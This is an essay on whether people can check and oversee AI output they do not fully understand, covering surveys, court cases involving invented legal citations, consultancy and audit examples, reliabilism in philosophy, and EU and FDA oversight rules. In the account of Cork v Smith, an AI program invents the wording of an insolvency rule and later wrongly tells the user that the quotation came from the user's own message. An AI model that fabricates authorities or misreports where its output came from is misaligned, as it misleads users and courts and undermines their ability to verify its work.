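*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known survey on the subject. It is by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, which sells one of the tools involved. In it, 319 knowledge workers reported when they thought critically while using generative AI and how much effort it took. They used tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot at least once a week, and they described 936 examples from their own work. The findings therefore cover a mixture of products rather than a single model.

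According to the summary in Campus Technology's *Study* (2025), people with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while people with more confidence in their own skills reported more. Trust in a tool may lead people to check it less, but the task could also explain both the higher trust and the lower critical thinking. Someone who uses a chatbot to correct the grammar of an email has good reason to trust it and little to think critically about. Lee and colleagues took features of the task into account in their analysis, which partly addresses this problem. It is harder to rule out that people who think well of their own skills also overstate how carefully they work.

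The respondents also said they spent less effort gathering information and more verifying what the AI had gathered, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. They fitted the AI's answer into their work instead of solving the problem themselves. The researchers worried that people who hand over routine tasks lose the practice that keeps their judgement sharp. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, has a similar fear about the law. He considers AI's mistakes a smaller long-term danger than people gradually losing the ability to recognise them, according to TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı*, a Turkish report on AI errors in English courts.

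The survey can't establish how many errors people let through, because it collected their accounts of their thinking and did not examine their work. Software vendors' surveys often report the percentage of workers who check AI output, but they are weak evidence. The vendor may sell a product that does the checking, respondents know what the responsible answer is, and "checking" can mean anything from a glance to hours of research. For example, a solicitor in a 2026 court case who asked an AI program more than once for the exact wording of a rule could honestly have answered in a survey that they had checked.

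### The rule that did not exist

*Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026) gives an unusually full record of the case. The judgment draws on 59 pages of the solicitor's chats with the program, along with internal messages and sworn statements, but does not identify the underlying model.

The law firm Pinsent Masons asked the High Court in London to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to a replacement because he was changing firms. The draft order also released him from liability for his work as a liquidator. On 20 March 2026, the court office passed on a question from Judge Mullen, who could find no express power to grant that release.

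A junior solicitor, called Lawyer A in the judgment, put the question to an AI program that the firm was piloting. The program first suggested rule 12.39 of the insolvency rules, which is about inspecting court files. Lawyer A then asked about rule 12.37, and the program answered that its fifth paragraph expressly covered release. When Lawyer A asked for the exact words, the program produced two clauses in the style of a statute, followed by advice to verify them on the government's legislation website. The real paragraph sets out who may apply when one of the outgoing office-holders is an administrator, and does not mention release.

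Lawyer A sent the invented text to a senior associate, Samantha Poulton, without mentioning AI. Poulton had once looked for such a power herself and found none. But she had known courts to grant these releases, so she thought Lawyer A had found something she had missed. On 30 March the partner, Steven Cottee, assumed the quotation was genuine and replied that the draft letter looked "good to go". Poulton then gave the letter only a cursory review because Cottee had checked it. The bank's partitioned teams may have had the same gap, but in this case one of the people involved described it under oath.

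After both approvals, Lawyer A asked the program again what the paragraph said. It returned the same invented text with another warning, and tried and failed to look up the rule. When Lawyer A asked where the quotation had come from, the program replied that it came from Lawyer A's own message. The reply sounded candid but was wrong. The program had produced the words itself ten days earlier, and Lawyer A had only asked it to put them in the letter.

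Lawyer A answered that the wording was more of a paraphrase. The program recommended spending a few minutes on the legislation website or, failing that, removing the quotation marks and rewording the passage. Nine minutes later, Lawyer A sent the letter to the court. The quotation marks were gone, but the invented clauses were still in italics under the words "provides as follows".

The program's output in these chats included repeated warnings to check the rule, unlike the persuasive output that the BCG consultants received. Lawyer A apparently never checked it. Lawyer A may have stopped noticing the warnings, but gave no statement, so the reason is unknown. When nearly every answer comes with advice to verify it, the advice does not help the user tell sound answers from invented ones.

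Only the judge's check worked. He normally decides such applications on the papers, among other electronic work, with no time set aside for them. But he knew this chapter of the rules, was surprised to learn of a clear power he had never noticed, and looked it up. The quotation prompted Mullen to open the rules, but Poulton, who had much the same reason to be surprised, assumed that her earlier search had been incomplete, presumably because a qualified colleague had supplied the quotation.

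#### A second letter, which somebody did check

On 14 April the court told the firm that the quoted words did not exist. Lawyer A asked the program for help with a reply and eventually pasted in the full text of the real rule. With this text in its input, the program produced an accurate answer: the quotation appeared nowhere in the rule, and the firm should admit this and withdraw the claim.

Lawyer A asked instead for an explanation of why the firm had cited that paragraph. Meanwhile, Poulton had asked where the wording came from and suggested it was a summary, and Lawyer A had agreed. Poulton wrote back that the letter should explain that the summary was "drawn from X Y and Z". Lawyer A copied her message into the chat, and the program filled in three sources. The resulting letter told the court that the invented clauses had been a summary conclusion from three real paragraphs.

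Poulton did check this letter, looking up the provisions it cited to make sure they were accurate. The provisions existed. The main falsehood was the letter's account of how the first letter had come to be written, which her check could not have revealed because the only evidence was in the chat records and Lawyer A's memory. Poulton admitted that she had been "confused" by the reference to paragraph 5, and following that up would probably have helped more than checking the rules again.

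Mullen accepted that Poulton and Cottee had not meant to mislead him. He made no final findings about anyone and left the matter to the solicitors' regulator, which was to consider whether Lawyer A had honestly believed the letters. He also wrote that a truthful explanation and an apology after the first letter might have ended the matter, apart from the clients' costs. Adam Feldman reviewed 100 recent American cases and found that serious consequences were markedly less common when lawyers admitted the error promptly, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *After the Hallucination* (2026), a post on a law blog. Some of that difference may arise because small mistakes are easier to admit.

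For the first letter, Lawyer A skipped the check that mattered, and two more senior lawyers approved the letter without doing it either. The firm had already warned staff in its AI policy about fabricated output and told them to check facts before relying on them. Poulton said she had not known at the time that AI could invent material in this way.

### Two thousand court decisions

It is harder to say how common such cases are. Most figures come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, the French lawyer Damien Charlotin's public database of court cases involving invented AI output, usually fake citations. It held 129 cases around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By December it held 712, with five or six new cases arriving each day, according to Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The latest count, from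 a vendor's blog, is 2,184 on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States (Vaquill AI, 2026). *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* (Ott, 2026) also gives a figure of more than 2,000.

The running total of court cases involving AI hallucinations can only rise, so it is a poor guide to whether the problem is getting worse. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an acceleration, because the 574 American cases in the first half of 2026 exceeded the 526 in all of 2025. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if the peak came early in the year. The fall might mean that lawyers have begun to read what they cite. Judges may also have grown tired of writing about each incident,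 or some cases from the most recent months may not have been reported yet.

Many of the people in the database are not professionals. In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, the barrister Matthew Lee traced 38 UK decisions, a number he treats as a minimum. Of these, 21 involved people representing themselves and 10 involved lawyers. A commercial analysis by LawDistrict, described in Legal Reader, attributes 60% of the American cases to people without a lawyer. So the headline figure of 2,000 overstates how often professional checking fails in court, although it also omits invented citations that nobody noticed.

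The same analysis sorted 3,609 errors by type. In 53% the cited case did not exist, in 26% a real case did not support what the filing claimed, and in 20% the quotation was false. The exact shares deserve some caution, but the types need different checks. Searching a legal database for a case's name shows within seconds whether the case exists, but someone has to read the case to find out whether the filing describes it correctly.

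Specialist legal software reduces the problem but does not remove it. Many of these tools retrieve documents from a legal database and then write an answer from them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading products of this kind. A lawyer who knows that the tool draws on real cases may feel safe checking less, which would be a mistake at those rates.

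A check can also catch errors in a draft without keeping errors out of the final version. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who wrote a brief with Claude. A law clerk read the first draft and caught some fabricated quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented them, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. Someone who corrects one spreadsheet cell can usually leave the others alone, but asking Claude for corrections created a new text, which needed its own check.

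Courts have an advantage because the other side is usually looking for mistakes. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the opposing party in *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar*, a second English case, told the court that it suspected AI had produced the documents. *Cork v Smith* had no opposing party, which Mullen thought made the court especially vulnerable because it had to rely on the solicitors to protect it from being misled.

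### A consultant's report and an auditor's tools

Clients who commission a report rarely have an opponent to check it for them. In 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a review to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations for about A$440,000. The review covered the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published it, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book credited to a law professor on a subject outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version in October disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

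Any reviewer who looked up the references would have found the problem. It is unclear whether Deloitte's reviewers skipped the reference list or read it and found it plausible. Invented references look much like real ones, and Rudge had the advantage of knowing the people cited. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That is a fair defence if the recommendations rested on Deloitte's own examination of the system. But in that case some of the references were there mainly to give the report legitimacy, and a reader who tried to trace the reasoning back to those sources would have found that they did not exist.

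In auditing, the concern is more about missing information than about a known error. In June 2025, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, published a review of how the country's six largest audit firms approve automated tools, some of which use AI. The firms had procedures for certifying a tool before auditors could use it, but they generally did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality afterwards. Where firms did track use, they did so largely for purposes such as managing licences.

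The firms did their check at the start, so it could not catch faults that appeared later. Similarly, JPMorgan's reviewers approved a model, but people went on editing its spreadsheets by hand. The period after approval matters more with a generative tool, because each answer is new and the supplier may replace the underlying model. A record of how many auditors opened the tool would be as uninformative as Urbanside's click records.

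The review covered automated tools in general, many of which generate no text, and it did not find that any audit had gone wrong because of AI. The firms may be getting good results from all of these tools, but a firm that does not measure their effect on quality can't show this and would struggle to notice if the results got worse.

### When people with AI do better

All of these cases came to light because somebody found an error, so we can learn little from them about how review usually goes. The best evidence in its favour also comes from BCG. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes a trial in which researchers measured how well 758 consultants worked unaided, then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On the tasks that involved inventing and marketing a new product, the consultants with GPT-4 completed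 about 12% more, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better.

The researchers also set a harder problem about a company's brands, chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. The consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation than those who worked alone. They had the relevant documents and were free to question GPT-4's output, and colleagues with the same training solved the problem without help. The consultants in the persuasion study faced the same kind of problem.

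One explanation for the difference is that errors were easier to see in the product tasks than in the brand problem. A consultant can read ten ideas for a new shoe and throw out the silly ones. The brand problem required combining financial data with interview notes, and a recommendation that overlooked something in the notes would read just as well as one that did not. To catch the omission, a consultant would have had to redo much of the analysis that the tool was supposed to save them from doing. The trial did not test this explanation or measure how much the consultants checked. The gains on the product tasks could have come mostly from GPT-4's drafts rather than from anyone's review of them.

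The trial also used a model from 2023. A current model might well solve the brand problem, in which case consultants who trusted it would do better than those who worked alone. They would still need a way to recognise the problems it gets wrong, and the trial did not label tasks by whether the model could do them.

Lawyers can check AI output more easily than consultants can. Most of what lawyers cite has an authoritative text, often free to read, and comparing a quotation with it takes a few minutes. The Louisiana clerk and Judge Mullen both caught fabrications this way, or in a similar way. A consultant has no official text for checking a recommendation to invest in one brand over another, and may have no faster option than redoing the analysis.

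## Is proven reliability enough without understanding?

A consultant who can check a chatbot's recommendation only by redoing the analysis has to decide whether to trust the chatbot. Several philosophers argue that people can rationally rely on a source without knowing how it works if they have good evidence that it is usually right.

### Knowing things through other people

The philosopher John Hardwig made this case about human experts in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He listed things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because life is too short and some of the evidence takes years of training to understand.

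Hardwig's answer was that person B has good reasons to believe a claim if B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe it. B's evidence is about A, such as the years A has spent studying the question. B may not understand A's reasons and might never be able to. Hardwig argued that B is still rational, and that someone who insisted on working everything out alone would hold cruder and less reliable beliefs.

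Experts rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. The team measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 involving short-lived subatomic particles called charmed particles. Many of the 99 authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number, and none of them knew the result if knowing it required personally checking all the work.

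Hardwig set limits on this trust. He said that a chain of people relying on each other must end with someone who has the evidence. In the bank's partitioned teams, people may have relied on each other in a circle, with no one holding the evidence. In *Cork v Smith*, the chain ended at a rule that a chatbot had invented. Hardwig also thought that a layperson could reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who was biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Bias matters more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument directly.

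Each step of the work by Hardwig's physicists made sense to somebody, but there may be nobody who can follow how a complex machine-learning model gets from input to output. The person relying on the model's output may have only a record of how often the model was right.

### What makes a process reliable

Reliabilism holds that a record of reliability can be enough. The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed the general theory, in which a belief is justified if it came from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If today's good cup came from a reliable machine, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if today's came from a bad machine by luck.

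Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations and called this view computational reliabilism. It holds that a researcher is justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation, even if no human could ever check every step. They named four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, agreement among models built in different ways, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They considered expert knowledge fairly weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

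Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended the theory to machine learning and sorted the evidence into three groups of "reliability indicators":

- technical performance, including accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and tests on unfamiliar data
- scientific practice, including the theories and concepts built into an algorithm and the expertise of the people who made it
- social scrutiny, including debate, replication and further testing by the wider community

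Durán uses a notorious example to show why the first group is not enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Its AUC was 0.954, which Durán describes as classifying about 95% of faces correctly. But AUC measures how well the network ranks criminals above non-criminals, not the share of faces it classifies correctly.

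Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with randomly shuffled labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. So the real labels did correspond to something in the photographs. But people were labeled "criminal" if the police wanted them or a court had convicted them, which depends on laws and social conditions as well as on conduct. Durán objected that the network had no connection to research on any of this. The network may have been good at sorting that collection of photographs, but its accuracy on them gave no grounds for believing that a stranger was a criminal.

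With all three groups included, computational reliabilism is much more demanding than trusting whatever has a high score, but it is also less definite. Durán acknowledges that he has not settled how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict, so two people could accept the theory and still disagree about the same tool.

### The example of medicine

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors already use treatments whose mechanism is unknown, because tests have shown what the treatments do. For example, they prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Refusing an accurate diagnostic tool because nobody can explain it would hold software to a higher standard than drugs. Doctors can also learn from experience which patients should avoid a drug, so they may know when it fails without knowing how it works.

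Even people who favour transparent AI accept part of this. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026) write in *Critical Engagement* that comparing enough of a model's outputs with existing data can show that it is reliable and fair, even if no one knows how it works.

The comparison with drugs is a good one, but it implies a high standard of evidence for AI tools. A drug trial typically assigns patients at random to receive the drug or not, then compares their outcomes. An accuracy study, even one as careful as the four-hospital test of Epic's sepsis model, doesn't show whether patients do better because of the tool. London's argument therefore supports using an opaque tool that has passed something like a drug trial, but gives much less support to using one that has only a good AUC.

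### When the next case is unlike the last

A tool's record shows how well it worked on past cases, but its user needs to know whether it will work on the next one. Durán describes a neural network, studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted which pneumonia patients were in most danger. It rated patients with asthma as low risk, which was statistically accurate because hospitals had been giving those patients extra care. If a hospital had sent them home because of the rating, they would have lost the care that kept their risk low.

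A reliabilist can reply that spotting this problem takes knowledge of asthma, not of neural networks. A doctor could enter two imaginary patients who differed only in having asthma, see that the one with asthma got a lower predicted risk, and object. That seems right, so the understanding a user needs may be mostly about the subject. But the doctor would have to think to test asthma, and a tool may have hundreds of inputs.

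Astronomers have a similar problem with less experience to guide them. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, discuss models that used data on a single galaxy to estimate, to within about 10%, how much matter its simulated universe contained. The models worked on new galaxies from the set of simulations used to train them but failed on galaxies from a second set, made with different software. Models trained on the second set also failed on the first.

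Researchers discovered this failure by testing the models, without examining their internals, which supports the reliabilist's view. But they could not easily tell which difference between the simulations had caused it, so they had little basis for predicting how the models would perform on a third set of simulations or on real galaxies.

Doboszewski and Elder think that scientists can trust an opaque method if the training data cover a wide range of physical possibilities, scientists track possible biases, and the method has proved reliable in a domain they have already explored with other methods. Beyond that domain, its results must also agree with those of independent methods. If these conditions hold, Doboszewski and Elder see little need to make the method explainable.

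Doboszewski and Elder give the example of a search for asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images. Volunteers marked 1,488 trails, and researchers used these to train an opaque classifier, which then flagged 2,487 possible new ones. Scientists inspected these and confirmed 1,701. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the opacity did no harm, and they are right about the project as a whole. But the scientists left nearly a third of the classifier's finds unconfirmed, so the reliable process was the classifier combined with human checking. The record of that process does not show that the classifier would be reliable alone.

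### A black box that needs opening

The same paper describes a case in which opacity does matter. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, has produced images of Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. To learn about the black hole from the images, scientists compare them with large simulations of the hot gas swirling around it. They listed eleven observed facts that a correct simulation should reproduce, and no simulation reproduced them all. Six experimental versions passed at first, but each failed at least one test when the scientists ran it for longer.

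The scientists could not tell whether the simulations had left out some of the physics, one of the eleven measurements was wrong, or the numerical methods were too crude, so they did not know what to change. Doboszewski and Elder consider this form of opacity more worrying than that of machine learning, and say that this black box should be opened.

A tool's record of success can justify using it while it works, but repairing it takes more than a record of its failures. Anything built on the tool also needs to be understood. Other researchers used simulations of this kind to train PRIMO, a program that sharpens black hole images by a factor of about two. PRIMO's training also used a mass estimate that came partly from the telescope's earlier results, so if its image agrees with the earlier one, that is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods.

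### An average and a single decision

Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic tool disagree about a patient. Computational reliabilism seems to recommend following whichever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that reliability can be measured at different levels, and that the doctor may be more reliable at one level and the tool at another.

In an invented example, the tool was right for 900 of 1,000 past patients and the doctor for 850, so the tool seems more reliable. But among the 100 of those patients who had previously had surgery, the tool was right for 60 and the doctor for 80. If today's patient has had surgery, the doctor seems more reliable. The patient is also under 40 and has diabetes, and taking each further detail into account could reverse the answer again. The group of similar patients soon becomes too small to show whether the tool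 or the doctor is more reliable.

The best reply is that every kind of judgement has this problem. A doctor who rejects the tool's advice is also relying on experience of other patients, usually less carefully recorded. Knowing the mechanism doesn't remove it either, because a drug with a well-understood mechanism still fails in some people.

The reply defends averages in general but leaves open which average to use, and some understanding helps with that choice. A doctor who knows that the tool learned from images without surgical scars has a reason to treat past surgery as important and to ignore, say, left-handedness. Without that knowledge, the doctor would have to wait for enough errors to reveal the pattern.

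### Reasons owed to the person affected

A patient who asks why she needs an operation may not be satisfied to hear that an accurate program recommended it. Lim and colleagues argue that this answer leaves out something she would need to see why the operation is better than the alternatives. They accept that such an answer may sometimes be enough, but do not try to determine when.

One reply is that justifying a decision differs from explaining it. Someone might, purely out of spite, report a colleague for stealing office supplies. The spite explains the report, but the theft justifies it. Likewise, when a program recommends an operation, a doctor could justify it by the size of the tumour without knowing whether the program gave size any weight.

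This works if the doctor can find the justification independently, but it works badly if a second AI system supplies one for whatever the first recommends. Lim and colleagues compare such a system to a skilled rhetorician a doctor has hired to defend all her decisions, including the bad ones. Hearing a good argument wouldn't help the patient judge a decision, because the rhetorician would offer one for a bad decision too.

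The reply is also weaker when the actual reason for a decision affects whether it is fair. Some US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder, who are not very worried about opacity in astronomy, think that these defendants may be entitled to know why they received a decision and to be sure that race was not the reason. Neither a high accuracy score nor a good argument devised afterwards would give a defendant that assurance.

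### Learning from a disagreement

Lim and colleagues focus mainly on what transparency does for doctors. They imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates and learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition to a certain disease, which she had overlooked. She changes her mind, and will know to consider the disease next time. If she had found the link was spurious, she could have rejected the advice for a good reason.

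With an opaque model, she would have two bad options. If the model has a better record than she does, keeping to her own plan is probably worse for the patient. If she defers to the model, she abandons her judgement without learning what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues regard this as a threat to her integrity, though a patient might reasonably care more about getting the right treatment. Losing the chance to learn seems more serious than the threat to her integrity, because it affects every later patient.

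However, explanations are not always informative. Lim and colleagues discuss an imaginary patient for whom a model recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy, largely because he likes badminton. Badminton might be a stand-in for something medically important or an accident of the training data, and the explanation doesn't show which. They also cite a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which explanations did not improve results when clinicians did not really understand them. They propose better design and training, which is reasonable but not yet evidence that explanations will help.

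Doctors can also learn from a tool that explains nothing, as the lung radiologists at Urbanside did. And if an opaque model is much more accurate than any transparent one, patients may gain more from its accuracy than from what their doctors would have learned. Lim and colleagues accept this, and claim only that learning is one reason to prefer a transparent model, a reason that others may outweigh.

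### A shared library and a program with one user

Physicists have long used software they don't understand. Almost nobody reads the code of a standard mathematical library before using it, and the physicist Larry Engelhardt thinks nobody should. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), he argues that such a library is safe to use because its methods are public and millions of people have used it for decades, so somebody would have noticed a systematic error.

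A simulation that an AI system has just written is as opaque to its user as a library, but it has no such history. Engelhardt calls it an artifact with "a population of one". It may run without errors and produce smooth graphs even if the physics is wrong. One person has to do all the testing that a whole community would share for a library, and has to do it again for the next program.

A reliabilist could answer that the simulation does have a track record, because the AI system that wrote it has written many other programs. If 95% of those were correct, this one probably is too. But that figure is an average over very different tasks, which is the same problem as in the example of the doctor's patients. A system that writes good websites may have no useful record on simulations of molecules. Asking the same system to write the program again doesn't add much evidence either. Engelhardt points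 out that two answers from one model tend to share its biases, so their agreement is weak evidence.

Engelhardt is probably too confident about libraries. The brain-imaging packages had thousands of users for about two decades, and one contained a bug for 15 years. Heavy use exposes errors that users can notice, such as a crash or an absurd answer, but it does little to expose errors that produce believable results. The real advantage of shared software is that one good test helps all its users. Eklund and colleagues learned something about thousands of studies by testing three packages, while an equally good test of a one-off simulation would reveal almost nothing about anyone else's.

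Engelhardt's rule is that people can safely delegate a task if they can still validate the result. He says validation is easy for a personal productivity app, whose faults show up in use, and hard for a physics simulation, whose faults don't. The rule comes from one teacher's experience, and Engelhardt says the field has no controlled studies yet. The rule still limits Hardwig's argument, because B can rely on A's judgment of a program only if A has examined it, and nobody else has examined a program that B has just generated.

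### Who has to judge the checks?

In its original form, reliabilism doesn't require people to know that their method is reliable. An analyst with an accurate valuation tool would be justified in believing its figures, and an analyst with a faulty one would not, even if the two had identical evidence. That may be a good definition of justification, but it can't help either analyst decide whether to rely on their tool.

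Durán and Formanek therefore added a requirement. People may believe a simulation's results without following its steps, but must give reasons if they claim that a checking procedure is reliable. For example, a simulation may use a random-number generator to set its starting conditions. If the numbers aren't really random, the results can't be trusted, however confident people are in the rest of the simulation. The reasons for trusting one check may rest on another check, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

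The two sides can agree that nobody needs to follow every step of an algorithm and still disagree about whether a particular validation routine is good evidence. Before 2016, the brain-imaging packages had many of the indicators that Durán accepts, including technical tests, expert developers and a long history of published use. He would say, fairly, that justification is provisional and that science corrected itself. But a researcher in 2010 needed to know whether tests on simulated noise were informative about real brains, and would not have learned that by counting the indicators.

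Somebody has to be able to answer such questions, but that doesn't have to be the user. A hospital doctor can rely on a statistician who has compared a tool's results with what happened to local patients, just as Hardwig's physicists relied on one another. The doctor doesn't need to follow the statistics, but does need to know which patients the test covered and whether the statistician was free to report bad news. Someone who writes a one-off simulation has to judge the checks themselves unless they find a statistician to do it.

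The invented valuation analyst is somewhere in between. If a colleague had found out when the tool's estimates are too high, the analyst could rely on that finding without knowing what a mean is, provided the warning had reached them. If no colleague ever checked, the firm's confidence in the tool isn't based on anyone's evidence, however many people share it.

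## Can people oversee a system they do not understand?

A warning about when the valuation tool overestimates would help the analyst catch some of its errors, but oversight takes more than that. An overseer has to notice that something may be wrong, judge whether it is, have the authority to act, and have time to do all this before the result takes effect.

Understanding a tool's calculation does not give people the authority or time to oversee it. A junior banker might understand the tool perfectly and still lack the authority to send a valuation back. Urbanside's breast radiologists had under three minutes per patient, however much they knew about software.

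People can notice an error without understanding the calculation if they have some idea of what the answer should look like. Judge Mullen didn't need to know how a language model works to be suspicious of the invented insolvency rule, because he knew the real rules. But some errors leave nothing to notice. When a sepsis model fails to flag a septic patient, the doctor sees no alert, just as she would for a healthy patient. She can find the omission only by examining the patient as if the model didn't exist, so the model saves her no work.

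Knowing how a tool calculates its results helps an overseer most with judging its output, though independent evidence can replace that knowledge, as it did for Urbanside's lung radiologists. An overseer who has neither, like the radiologists who used the bone-age tool, has to choose between their own opinion and the tool's track record.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. The company that develops a system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation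 that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of these requirements.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Clause (a) covers understanding the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitoring it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance.
- Clause (b) covers staying aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The Act describes it as relying on the output automatically or too much.
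- Clause (c) covers interpreting the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available.
- Clause (d) covers deciding not to use the system, or disregarding, overriding or reversing its output.
- Clause (e) covers intervening in its operation or halting it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Clause (a) is more about knowing when a system fails than knowing how it works. A hospital could meet much of this requirement with a good study of how a sepsis model performs on its own patients, and no doctor would have to understand the model's weights. Clause (c) is similar, because a doctor who knows what counts as a high sepsis score at her hospital can interpret a score without knowing how the model produced it.

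Clause (b) is the weakest of the five because awareness of a bias may not protect against it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also note that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider has to enable awareness of the bias but doesn't set the overseer's caseload, and a rushed employee will find it hard to doubt a system even when the on-screen warning is clear.

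Clauses (d) and (e) give the overseer the means to act. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" might well include time, but neither article sets a minimum amount of time.

A further paragraph covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because two people who each rely on the other can leave the same gap as the bank's juniors and seniors. National or EU law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if applying it would be disproportionate, although a false match in those settings can be especially harmful.

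A provider can comply with Article 14 by making good oversight possible. Whether the overseer then oversees the system well depends largely on the workplace.

#### The new dates

Providers and deployers don't have to meet any of these high-risk duties yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already come under EU safety law, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows a delay from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

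Many existing systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the high-risk duties apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore keep using a hiring tool from 2026 without Article 14 ever applying to it, as long as nobody significantly changes the tool's design.

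### What an American clinician must be able to review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a medical device. Since 2016, the law has exempted some software that advises clinicians, on four conditions. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it. The EU's AI Act adds human oversight to systems that are already regulated, whereas in the US, a clinician's ability to review the basis for a recommendation is one of the conditions for leaving software unregulated. The FDA treats software that doesn't meet this condition as a device rather than banning it.

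The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), isn't binding, but it describes what the agency expects a developer to supply. Clinicians should be able to find out which patients the program is for, what information it uses, how its developer built and tested it, and how well it did in those tests. For each patient, they should also see the relevant facts and what data is missing. The FDA wants them to understand the general method and how its logic applied to the patient, but doesn't expect them to retrace the arithmetic.

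One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows how demanding its standard can be. A program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The label states the program's purpose, intended users and overall performance, and the doctor has enough time and training to assess the studies behind it. The program still doesn't meet the standard, because the doctor can't tell which parts of the patient's record it used or which variables mattered most to its suggestion. She also can't find out whether the developer tested it on separate data, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity. The large number of cases makes the program look trustworthy, but without these details she has no basis for deciding whether the results apply to her patients.

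The FDA also considers how much time the user has, which Article 14 does not do explicitly. It assumes that a clinician making a critical, urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. A sepsis alarm is a device for the same reason.

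Lawyers have criticised this part of the guidance. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't defined "time critical", so a developer may not know whether the term applies to a program. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the agency bases its concern about automation bias on one 2004 paper. That paper, from an aeronautics conference, is thin support for a medical policy, but later experiments with doctors provide better support.

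Those experiments also bear on a limit of the test, which covers the information a clinician receives but not what the clinician does with it. The exception is usability testing, which the FDA says some developers may need. A doctor could have every item on the list and accept the recommendation without reading any of them.

### When the suggestion is wrong

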